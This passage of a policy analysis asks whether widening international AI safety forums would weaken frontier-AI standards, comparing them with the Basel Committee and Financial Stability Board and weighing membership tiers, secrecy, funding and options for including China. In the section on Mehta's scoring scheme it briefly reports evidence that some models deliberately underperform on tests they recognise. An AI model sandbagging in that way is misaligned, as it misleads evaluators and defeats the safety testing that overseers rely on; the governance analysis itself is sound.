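The United States had rejected the idea before Burnham published his guardrails. In September, Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes the post and reports that the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. On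 19 November, at the meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Xi's position at the same meeting was closer to Burnham's. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he called for AI to remain under human control, which is the Compact's central principle. But China has its own view of who should write the rules. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development, called for a governance framework based on broad consensus among all countries (People's Daily, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). On 4 November another spokesperson, rejecting a British agency's warning about Chinese hacking,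 said that new rules on the cybersecurity risks of AI should come from the UN. She added that Britain's behaviour would damage its credibility in global cooperation on AI safety (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026).

Neither Chinese statement was a reply to the Compact, but they suggest that Beijing might accept a text about human control and still object to Britain as its broker, or to independent experts examining Chinese companies. Washington objects to global rules as such. A compact weak enough for both to sign could resemble the New Delhi declaration, even though only about 20 governments would have negotiated it.

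## Whether the financial record applies to frontier AI

Britain's choice of the G20 for its Compact would bring China, India and Brazil into negotiations on frontier AI, much as the G20 brought them into the making of bank rules in 2009. Someone who thinks this is safe could argue from the banking record as follows:

1. Widening the Basel Committee did not weaken its rules.
2. Rules lose strength mainly when governments defend firms at home that a rule would hit hard.
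3. Most countries that might join an AI forum have no such firms.
4. The other conditions that let countries agree on bank rules also exist in AI, or governments can create them.

Widening an AI forum therefore need not weaken its standards on risk, though some kinds of widening could still do harm. This conclusion depends on all four premises, and the banking evidence bears directly on only the first two.

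### How far the banking evidence goes

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the first premise, which is that there is no sign that widening weakened the rules. The Basel Committee watered down about the same share of its proposals before and after it widened. But the crisis pushed requirements up just as the new members arrived, and this could have hidden a loss. If a committee of 13 would have agreed on a 9% common equity requirement after the crisis, and the larger one settled on 7%, the new rule would still look much stricter than the old 2%, and the two-point loss would be invisible. The new members also had little influence, so a forum that gave newcomers a real part in the drafting would take a risk that the Basel Committee mostly avoided.

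The claim about home firms rests on Haselmann and colleagues' study of leaked positions, which covers none of the 2009 entrants. The best-documented case of resistance by the entrants doesn't fit the claim well. When emerging members helped block higher risk weights on government bonds, they were protecting their governments' borrowing costs more than bank profits. A government can therefore weaken a rule to protect its own direct interest, which counting firms alone would not reveal.

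### Which countries have firms to defend

The companies that build the most capable models are concentrated in the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). All other countries share the remaining 10% or so.

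| | Developers of advanced models | In the Network | Would a costly rule on frontier models hurt firms at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others | Yes | Yes, more than anywhere else |
| China | Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent and others | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which an American company owns | Yes | Somewhat |
| France | Mistral | Yes | Somewhat |
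| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Somewhat |
| India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa | None close to the frontier | Kenya only | Hardly |

Most candidates for membership resemble the countries in the last row, so the premise holds for them. The table also shows that the government with the most firms to defend is already in the Network. If the Basel pattern carries over, most of the danger of dilution in a small forum comes from its existing members.

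China is the exception because, if it joined a forum that worked by consensus, a second government with large developers would have a veto. How often it used the veto would depend on how often rules burdened American and Chinese firms unequally. For example, a rule might require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply by switching it off, but one that has published its model for download can't, because it doesn't control the copies. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models, so China would probably object, as France and Germany objected to the output floor. France might well object too, since Mistral also publishes models. By contrast, a rule that every developer must, before releasing a model, test whether it helps with biological weapons would burden the two countries' firms about equally.

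Admitting China would also bring in developers that a standard would otherwise not cover. Some already take part in Chinese-led governance work. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which recommends a system centred on the UN. Their contributions don't show that they shape the Chinese government's position.

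*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and companies in many more countries could afford to build one. Countries with no AI industry to defend now may have one by then, which is a reason to agree on rules with them early. The Basel Committee could not do this because its new members already had large banks when they joined.

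### Governments that want access

A government whose country has no AI developers still has interests in AI. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its July dialogue in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

Countries that buy AI from abroad could push for stricter or looser standards. They bear some of the harm and get none of the developers' profits, so they might want strict rules, as the emerging economies wanted stricter rules for American and British banks in 2009. But they also want good models soon and at a low price. A few weeks of testing before release would do them little harm, though a rule about who may have a model at all could hurt them badly, and they may not trust the reasons for it.

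They had grounds for suspicion in June 2026, when the Trump administration cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, over security concerns. Days later, AI executives had lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian, France. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters afterwards that he hoped common standards would help to secure continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The Kenyan or Brazilian government would probably sign a standard on those terms, but it would have good reason to put most of its effort into the access clauses and little into the risk thresholds. The New Delhi declaration also gave more attention to access than to risk, and no one had to oppose safety to bring that about.

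### An agreed measure

Bank supervisors have an agreed figure to check, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. They have argued for decades about the weights, but loans go bad often enough to show when a weight was too low. AI has no such figure, and the Network's members have not even agreed whether evaluators need a model of how a tested ability leads to harm.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at a Basel-style measure. It covers models that companies use internally, often before anyone outside has seen them, and gives each one three scores.

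The first one estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1: autonomy, which is how independently the model acts, and reach, which is how many systems and people it affects. With 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, the score is 40. An assessor who put autonomy at 0.4 would get 20.

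The second score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to testers who are independent or have better access. A hundred hours by fully independent testers count as 100 if they can examine the model's internals, but as 20 if they use the ordinary public interface. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack. A model with a high damage score or low consistency would need tighter controls, such as isolation from networks and outside audits, just as riskier loans need more capital.

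Mehta defends the use of estimated damage scores by pointing out that risk-weighted assets are estimates too and have still been useful. But loan losses eventually expose a bad estimate, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check a damage score against. Mehta acknowledges that the weights for testers' access are placeholders.

Another weakness of the scale is that it measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. If every company's systems became twice as autonomous in a year, their autonomy factors would stay the same. Mehta also cites evidence that some models deliberately do worse on tests they recognise, a problem bank examiners don't face when they assess mortgages.

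When there is no settled measure, a member can weaken a standard without outsiders noticing. Lall thought the Committee had done this to its liquidity rules by relaxing the assumptions behind them. In AI, a member could ask for shorter tests, or for testers to have less access, while the standard nominally stayed the same. Each additional member makes such a request more likely. Still, more than 100 countries adopted the 1988 accord even though its risk weights were crude. Governments could start with something they can count, such as the computing power used in training, and refine it later.

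### Pressure to adopt, and a crisis to begin with

Countries with no seat on the Basel Committee adopted its rules largely to gain access to foreign markets and investors. The equivalent in AI would be access to frontier models. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow them (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes a tougher proposal by Robert Trager and others. An international organisation would certify that a country's oversight meets the standard, and members would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate and against products containing those countries' AI.

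How many countries need to comply depends on what the standard regulates. The legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner, in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), explains that the Financial Action Task Force has had more trouble than the Basel Committee getting countries to comply. One reason is that money laundering happens in many more countries than have large international banks, and these countries differ widely in their ability and willingness to act. A rule on how companies train and test frontier models would be like a Basel rule, because only a few governments would have to enforce it. A rule on how people use the models would be more like the Task Force's, because nearly every government's enforcement would matter.

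Withholding access gives the United States little power over China, which has its own developers. Those developers could also supply countries that the United States turned away, whereas in 1988 a bank shut out of New York and London had nowhere comparable to go. The June order showed that a country can lose access without having broken any standard. Some governments will decide to join a forum that promises access, and others will decide to buy elsewhere.

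Enforcement would also need someone with the power to inspect AI companies. SiliconANGLE notes that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant, while companies train models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into. Banks are opaque too, but supervisors have the legal right to examine their books. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for the development and release of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

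Governments can build up inspection powers but can't arrange a shared crisis, and the nearest thing to one so far is alarm about cyberattacks. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FSB began gathering information from its members about the risks of Mythos. In August Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, asking jurisdictions to support the safe release of frontier models as a priority. The FSB was still considering what it could do within its mandate. Fear of cyberattacks also led Washington to restrict or delay access to new models twice in the summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

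These events have drawn officials' attention, but they have not caused losses on the scale of the 2008 crisis, so they put much less pressure on governments to agree. The UN panel raised the possibility that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it will be too late to act on it.

### Secrecy and rivalry

Bank supervisors keep much of their data confidential, mostly for commercial reasons, but the rules and the risk weights are public. Tests of frontier models can involve national security. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information that its designers don't want to spread. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts the Treasury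 and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST, which works on measurement and standards, only a consultative role.

Of all the conditions, secrecy gives the best reason to keep a forum small. It already limits what the Network's ten members can tell one another, and every new member adds to the risk of a leak. This is like the largest member of the Basel Committee keeping its risk weights secret, so that other members could neither check its judgements nor copy them. Trager's scheme would ease part of the problem by having each country inspect its own developers, so fewer secrets would have to cross borders. But the Basel Committee's reviews, which also leave inspection to national authorities, graded Russia "compliant" while its banks were failing. A forum that never saw a test result could make the same mistake about a developer.

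Rivalry between the United States and China is also sharper than in 2009, when Washington needed Beijing's help with the markets. Now Washington restricts which advanced chips China can buy, and the World Internet Conference names technological decoupling as one of the main obstacles to cooperation. Proposals from the industry changed within weeks. In May, Lehane suggested a global body in which China might take part, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). By the Évian summit in June, he described a forum for "the different democratic countries". In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented new state and federal measures as the groundwork for a global framework led by the United States.

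Governments are still talking. Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB for seven years and is now Canada's prime minister, met Xi Jinping in November. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the Canadian account says they agreed to strengthen cooperation but mentions no mechanism or timetable. Rivalry seems to harm technical work less. *International AI Institutions* cites research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. A standard on frontier risk would involve both technical questions, such as how to run a test, and political ones, such as how high a score is too high.

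### A year in banking and a year in AI

AI also changes much faster than banking. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

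METR found that the best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. The first Basel III text took 12 months. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, task length would grow about tenfold in that time (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If the trend held, a forum that started work today and matched the Committee's pace would publish its text when models could manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The UN panel estimates a slower doubling, every four to seven months. The table uses METR's estimate and the panel's seven-month figure.

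| Time taken | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (one Basel consultation) | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months (first Basel III text) | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 20 months (the Network's first best-practice document) | 47 times | 7 times |
| 5 years (Basel II) | 100,000 times | 380 times |

Even at the slower rate, a rule that named a fixed level of ability would be out of date within a year or two. The bottom row is not a forecast, though, and a model that can work for ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

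Delay therefore matters more in AI than it did in Basel. Suppose widening made a forum a third slower, so that a 12-month job took 16 months. The four extra months would have mattered little to the Basel Committee, since its members took years to apply the text anyway. At METR's rate, AI models would improve about 22-fold in 16 months, compared with tenfold in 12. Keeping the forum small would not solve the problem, though, since the Network took 20 months.

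The form of a rule may matter more than the number of members. A capital requirement is a ratio, so when a bank doubles its lending, the capital it needs also doubles without regulators having to meet. An AI rule could work the same way if it required more testing and tighter controls as a model's abilities grew. Mehta proposes this, with scores recalculated over weeks or a few quarters, a review of the reporting rules at least once a year, and triggers that tighten controls as soon as a model crosses a preset danger threshold. This approach depends on a measure that members trust.

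### What others have concluded from the financial bodies

At Évian, Carney likened the proposed AI forum to the FSB, according to an OpenAI official quoted by Semafor. Most people who make such comparisons are more interested in how the financial bodies set and enforce rules than in who belongs to them.

Skinner gives the most cautious assessment. She thinks the financial bodies have coordinated principles fairly well and that soft law is more agile than treaties. But the officials who agree the standards do not answer to their members' legislatures, and because outsiders can't see who sits in the working groups, special interests could capture them. She expects challenges to the bodies' legitimacy to grow as they take on more. Microsoft, which published her chapter, would have to follow any AI standard, though her warning about capture does not favor large companies.

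Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) is more favorable. It advises the G7 to accept the companies' offer of a common standards body if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Its models are the Financial Action Task Force, which blacklists countries that don't comply, and Basel III, which national regulators enforce. The Task Force is the better example of pressure, since the United States has still not adopted the 2017 part of Basel III. The commentary also wrongly describes the Basel Committee as a G7 creation after the 2008 crisis, but the Committee was already more than 30 years old by then.

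In 2023, Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization and cited the Task Force as one of its precedents. The organization would set international standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They doubted that it could keep its standards up to date and saw no easy way to persuade countries to take part.

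The heads of the leading companies want different kinds of regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. It would check models before release and, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), could slow the industry if necessary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block a release, like the US aviation regulator. Axios notes that both, like Sam Altman of OpenAI, want the United States to set the terms. It also notes that critics expect the rules to favour the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers and staff that certification requires.

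Basel II partly supports these critics, since the largest banks helped to shape it before others knew much about the plans. The largest AI companies are proposing the standards body itself and have already put the idea to heads of government at a lunch. If the same thing happens in AI, countries that join in five years will do so after the important choices have been made.

### The risk of staying small

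New members might weaken a standard, but without them a few governments might write a good standard that everyone else ignores. *International AI Institutions* describes both risks. Broad bodies tend to be slow and to settle for the least that everyone will accept, but a body that leaves out important countries, especially China, may produce a fractured system that doesn't work.

There are already signs of a split. China has its own organisation in Shanghai, and at a UN summit in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool the world's resources for testing AI models. Excluded countries could soon get their tests elsewhere. Some people who discussed the UN's Geneva meeting with Tanner and colleagues saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, although others found the talks abstract.

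The best evidence for a small club is the 1988 Basel accord. It spread far beyond the rich countries that wrote it because they supervised the markets that banks from other countries wanted to enter. An American-led AI club would have a similar advantage over countries that depend on American models, as long as Chinese models are a poor substitute.

Countries outside a governance body can also do more harm in AI than in finance. When a country ignores the Basel rules, its own depositors are usually the first to suffer. A model that one country fails to control can reach a user in a second country who harms people in a third. Today that is mainly a reason to include China. Leaving out Brazil or Indonesia would barely reduce a forum's coverage of developers, though the forum would lose their help in reporting incidents and enforcing rules on use.

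If every country except China applied a standard, it would cover about 85% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. With China in the forum, it could cover nearly all of it, but rules that burden Chinese developers more than American ones would probably not survive. Whether a strict rule without China is better than a milder one with it depends on the danger. If a single published model could help someone make a biological weapon, a model from the uncovered 15% could defeat the strict rule's purpose, so the milder rule would be safer as long as it still required the test. If the danger is an accident inside a company's own systems, a strict rule protects people wherever it applies, so there is less reason to weaken it to get China's signature.

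## Ways to widen an AI forum, and what each would cost

An AI forum that wants China's help with one problem, or Brazil's help with another, can offer something short of full membership. In 2009, new members of the Basel Committee and the FSB got most things as a package: a seat, a part in the consensus and the same duties as everyone else. An AI forum could decide separately whom to admit, which tasks they join, what vote they have, what conditions they must meet and what help they receive.

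### Whom to admit

The financial bodies mostly took their new members from the G20's list, but AI forums have used several other criteria. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classified 15 AI bodies and agreements by how countries get in. In their classification, four, including the Network, screen members for shared values such as democracy and human rights. Four others are open to any country, six are regional groups or clubs, and only one, the OECD's AI principles, admits countries by capability. The bodies that screen for values focus more on rights and safety than the open ones, which give more attention to development and national sovereignty.

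A capability test suits a forum that hopes to grow, because a government that fails one can hire engineers, whereas a government that fails a values test would have to change its politics. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a capability test for the Network. Candidates would have to show a minimum of expertise and capacity, and the Network would reach other countries through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD and the G20. The worry is that admitting countries that could not contribute, even ones that share its members' values, would make the Network less nimble.

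*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar criteria for the AI summits: a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its pool of experts and its regulation. Its provisional list of 16 contains nine of the Network's ten members, four EU countries, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The list omits Kenya, the remaining Network member, and includes no African or Latin American countries. Choosing members by capability can thus bring in China, the most important addition for covering developers, while making the group look even more like a rich countries' club.

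An entry test that keeps a forum small would not satisfy António Guterres, who told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The World Internet Conference found that 118 of the 193 UN members have taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven have taken part in all of them. A small forum would leave most of those 118 countries out.

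### Core members, associates and observers

One option is to let more countries in but give them different rights. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a paper for the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three kinds of membership.

| | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, see all shared material | Take part in all activities, lead working groups, help run the Network |
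| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just starting | Join working groups, see some shared material, watch decisions being made | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | Join particular groups or projects, see selected material | Give expert advice, help with public engagement |

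The FSB also gives its member jurisdictions unequal numbers of seats, from one to three, depending on the size of their economies, their financial markets and how they organise their regulators, but extra seats carry no extra votes. Associates in the Network would have less formal power than Indonesia has ever had in the FSB.

Not having a vote may matter less to associates than it seems. Officials from the 2009 entrants told Andrew Walter that they valued learning most, and an associate could learn a good deal in a working group without voting. The lack of a vote would matter more if associates could never move up, so the scheme needs a published route to core membership and a date on which the core members must consider each associate.

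Applying the criteria strictly could also demote existing members. In late 2024, according to CSIS, neither Kenya nor Australia had said clearly whether it would set up an institute. Both might then have become associates, in which case Kenya, the Network's only developing country, would have lost its vote.

The Network would first have to decide how voting works. In 2024 it had no formal procedure, and by default it acted when everyone agreed or when willing members opted in. CSIS would like each member's say to grow with its contribution of money, time and expertise, and expected this to make the United States and Britain the leaders. The result would depend on which contributions counted. Britain's institute had about $65 million a year and most others had around $10 million. If the nine others had $10 million each and votes followed budgets, Britain would hold 42% of the votes (65 of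 155) and the United States 6%. If votes followed technical work, the United States would do much better, since the Network's first best-practice document draws heavily on American work.

Adan and colleagues suggest two ways to include China. Its government could become an associate, much as Britain invited Chinese officials to only some sessions at Bletchley Park. Or the Network could admit Chinese researchers and institutions as observers, without the government. Their candidates include a policy institute at Tsinghua University; the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used platform for testing models; and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry that runs its own tests. The academy is the closest of these to the government, so it would be the most useful for reaching official positions and the hardest for Washington to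 accept.

China may see little reason to accept associate status in the Network, without a vote, when Kenya has one. In 2024 it had no AI organisation of its own as an alternative, but it now leads one that 29 countries founded in July 2026.

The scheme keeps companies at a greater distance. They would observe groups that need their expertise, such as one defining dangerous capabilities, but not the group that sets the Network's priorities. To qualify, they might have to show that they had kept their voluntary safety promises. Adan and colleagues also advise against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network. Companies cooperate with the American and British institutes largely because they are based in those countries, and the Network has no similar leverage over them.

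These limits would make it harder for the largest companies to shape standards early and in private, as the largest banks did with Basel II. But a company could still persuade its own government first, as some large banks seem to have done before talks in Basel.

### Different groups for different standards

A forum could bring together different countries for different tasks instead of ranking its members. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three combinations on responsiveness (how quickly each could write and revise standards), legitimacy and expertise.

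| | Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Global membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Ten countries and the EU, mostly rich and allied to the United States | The same group plus China, or only the two powers | The AI committee of two worldwide standards organisations, ISO and IEC |
| Responsiveness | High | Medium | Low |
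| Legitimacy | Low | Medium | High |
| Expertise | High | High | Low |
| Best suited to | Testing methods, safety thresholds | Procedures that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents | Shared vocabulary, and standards that let systems work together |

The Seoul signatories would write standards through the Network and could later submit them to ISO and IEC for wider adoption. Most of the institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff for this. China and existing standards organisations might also resist the plan.

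China would send a body such as the industry ministry's academy to the second group. The paper favours a small setting because Americans distrust China's conduct in large standards organisations. It also allows for talks between only the United States and China, since China might not want to join a group full of American allies. Other countries could then copy what the two largest AI powers had agreed.

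The global track already exists in the ISO and IEC committee, which in August 2024 had 39 participating members and 26 observers. It had published 31 AI standards and was preparing 35 more. Each country sends its national standards organisation, so a safety institute would act as an adviser or provide an expert. Members usually revise standards only every five years, so a standard on testing agents would be badly out of date by the time it was revised.

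These ratings are the authors' judgements, made before any of the groups had a record. The Network, which closely resembles the first group, has since taken 20 months to finish one guidance document, so the "high" rating for responsiveness now looks too generous. The most useful idea is that the three tracks can run at once. A country might work with 60 others on a vocabulary without any of them having a say in how the Network tests models for biological weapons.

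The sources disagree about safety thresholds. The standards paper uses them as its example of what the Seoul group should write. Adan and colleagues think the acceptable level of risk is a question of values, which the Network should leave to others. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, likewise thinks each country may rightly want to set its own thresholds, although institutes can agree on how likely an event is. Basel's 8% capital minimum was this kind of political choice, and ministers and central bank governors backed it. If the Network sticks to measurement, widening it cannot directly weaken a threshold, but it remains unclear who would set one.

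Velasco and colleagues would split the summits in a similar way. Their 16 countries would handle the governance of advanced AI and set the agenda for it, and political declarations would focus on that topic. A second track, open to more countries, would cover public-interest uses of AI, and the host would set its agenda. A year later, the New Delhi summit did nearly the reverse, putting everything into one declaration.

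Scientific assessment shows that a broad group can work on severe risk if its members advise rather than decide. China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Rwanda are among the governments that nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the United States is not on the report's list.

### What a new member should have to promise

The charter of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) commits members to keep their financial sectors open and transparent, apply international standards, undergo peer reviews and take part in monitoring what they have agreed. The FSB's *Leading by example* adds an outside assessment by the IMF and the World Bank every five years. The Network has no comparable requirements. It could require members to use its agreed testing methods or explain publicly why they had not.

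The forum could also require new members to have a working AI safety institute. According to CSIS, the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff in 2024, mostly technical. This rule would ensure that new members could do some of the work, unlike many of the officials who joined the Basel working groups in 2009 without enough data or specialists. But $10 million a year for an institute is a lot for a poor country, and Adan and colleagues point out that it would be wasteful for every country to build one just to join. Ten neighbours sharing an institute would each pay $1 million a year.

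Security is a harder condition to set, because each new member is another place secrets can leak from. Suppose each of ten members has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). Adding six members with the same 1% chance raises it to 14.9%, but if weaker security gives those six a 3% chance each, it rises to 24.7%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a member's security can matter more than the number of members.

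Thurnherr offers a way round this by sorting material according to how much damage a leak could do.

- The British and American institutes could share lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software and definitions of AI incidents with the whole Network by default.
- They would decide case by case on early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed testing methods and results for models already on the market.
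- They would keep back results for unreleased models, access to those models, their weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, or share them only with a few trusted allies.

Most of what a newcomer needs in its first years is in the first group. The Network could therefore admit members on ordinary terms and require strict security only from those that want the rest. Thurnherr calls the sorting provisional, and some items could move. For example, a detailed method for getting a model to reveal a dangerous ability helps criminals use that ability as well as helping institutes test for it.

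The financial bodies are an imperfect guide for peer review. The Financial Stability Board's *Peer Reviews* explains that its country reviews do not assess compliance with international standards, and the Basel Committee's reviews only compare texts. Reviewers of an AI institute could check its work directly by repeating one of its tests on a public model and comparing the results. If the institute reported that the model broke into a computer system in 10 of 100 attempts, and the reviewers found that it did so in 30 of 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference. This kind of review would not require anyone to reveal secrets.

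*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests further criteria for reviewers. It grades countries on how they cooperate on emergencies, and belonging to an international organisation earns only a C. The top grade requires arrangements to share information across borders, joint publications and practical exercises. The paper also looks at whether a country trains officials from other countries and publishes tools that others can use. A review using these criteria would reward activity, but it would miss exercises that governments keep secret.

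Existing members would have to meet any conditions set for new members, as they did in the FSB. If the Network reviewed Nigeria's institute but not America's, it would have trouble finding countries willing to join.

### Help for members with little money

Setting membership conditions without helping countries meet them would keep out most of those that widening is meant to include. The Bank for International Settlements pays for most of the work of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and houses its staff, which the FSB puts at about 35. Helleiner reports that the members considered a membership fee and rejected it, and he thinks a fee would have made the FSB accountable to all of them. An AI forum has no equivalent of the Bank to fund it.

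Adan and colleagues propose joint funding, with contributions that are voluntary at first and later perhaps based on the size of each member's economy. Under size-based dues, a country with 1% of the members' combined output would pay $60,000 toward a $6 million budget. The fund would support a small secretariat and pay for poorer members to take part in working groups. The Global Partnership on AI's trouble with voluntary contributions is a reason to move quickly to fixed dues.

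Sharing tools is cheaper. Britain's institute has published Inspect, a toolkit for testing language models, and Singapore's has published Moonshot. A new institute that uses them can save months of programming, and its results will be easier to compare with other institutes' results. It still needs computing power and engineers who understand the results.

Secondments could help widen an AI forum. Members lend officials to the FSB's secretariat, and an engineer from Nairobi could similarly spend a year at the UK's AI Security Institute in London. She would learn how British testers work and whom to call afterwards. Incumbents in Basel have long kept their influence through such knowledge and contacts. The lending institute would lose a member of staff for the year, which one with 25 people can manage but one with four may not be able to.

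Countries could also share an institute. The EU already holds one place in the Network for its 27 countries, although France also has its own. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for an African institute that would study large-scale risks on the continent, develop tests locally and represent African priorities abroad. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, wanted a study within six months on what prevents poorer countries from setting up institutes, with plans to build them within two years.

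Southeast Asia has gone further on paper. In October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, the region's association of governments, declared that they would set up an AI safety network. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reports that Malaysia would put a formal proposal to ministers in January. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the ministers still had to work out how to pay for it. At the New Delhi summit, researchers started a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, arguing that AI was spreading quickly through places with weak institutions (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026)). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that developing countries pool money for shared infrastructure and set up lasting "practice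 spaces" for working together.

If a regional institute worked, it could hold a seat for all its members. Helleiner suggested the same for the FSB, on the model of the IMF, where groups of countries share a representative. But one official would then have to speak for governments that may disagree. Indonesia has joined the Shanghai organisation and Singapore belongs to the Network, and an ASEAN seat would have to represent both.

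### Three ways to widen the Network

Suppose the Network's ten members were choosing between three options:

- **Six full members.** Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa join on equal terms. None has a developer close to the frontier.
- **China in one group.** China joins a working group on AI incidents, which defines what counts as one and how governments should respond.
- **Regional groups.** The Network sets up consultative groups like the FSB's, which let outsiders comment on its work but not decide anything.

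The table gives the likely effect of each way of widening a forum and the basis for that judgement. "Evidence" means evidence from bank regulation or the Network's own short history. Using the banking record assumes that AI is similar enough to banking. That assumption is less safe for effects on speed and secrecy than for effects on influence.

| | Six full members | China in one group | Regional groups |
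|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of newcomers | Small at first, except on languages (evidence) | Large within the group (conjecture) | Very small (evidence) |
| Legitimacy | Higher among the six, little change elsewhere (some evidence) | Higher in Beijing, unclear elsewhere (conjecture) | Slightly higher in many countries (weak evidence) |
| Speed | Slightly slower or unchanged (mixed evidence) | Slower in that group only (conjecture) | Unchanged, but takes up staff time (evidence) |
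| Stringency | Probably unchanged for testing methods (conjecture) | At risk if a rule hits one country's firms harder (evidence from Basel's incumbents) | Probably unchanged (conjecture) |
| Implementation | Better with money and reviews, doubtful without (some evidence) | Hard to check (conjecture) | Methods spread unevenly (weak evidence) |

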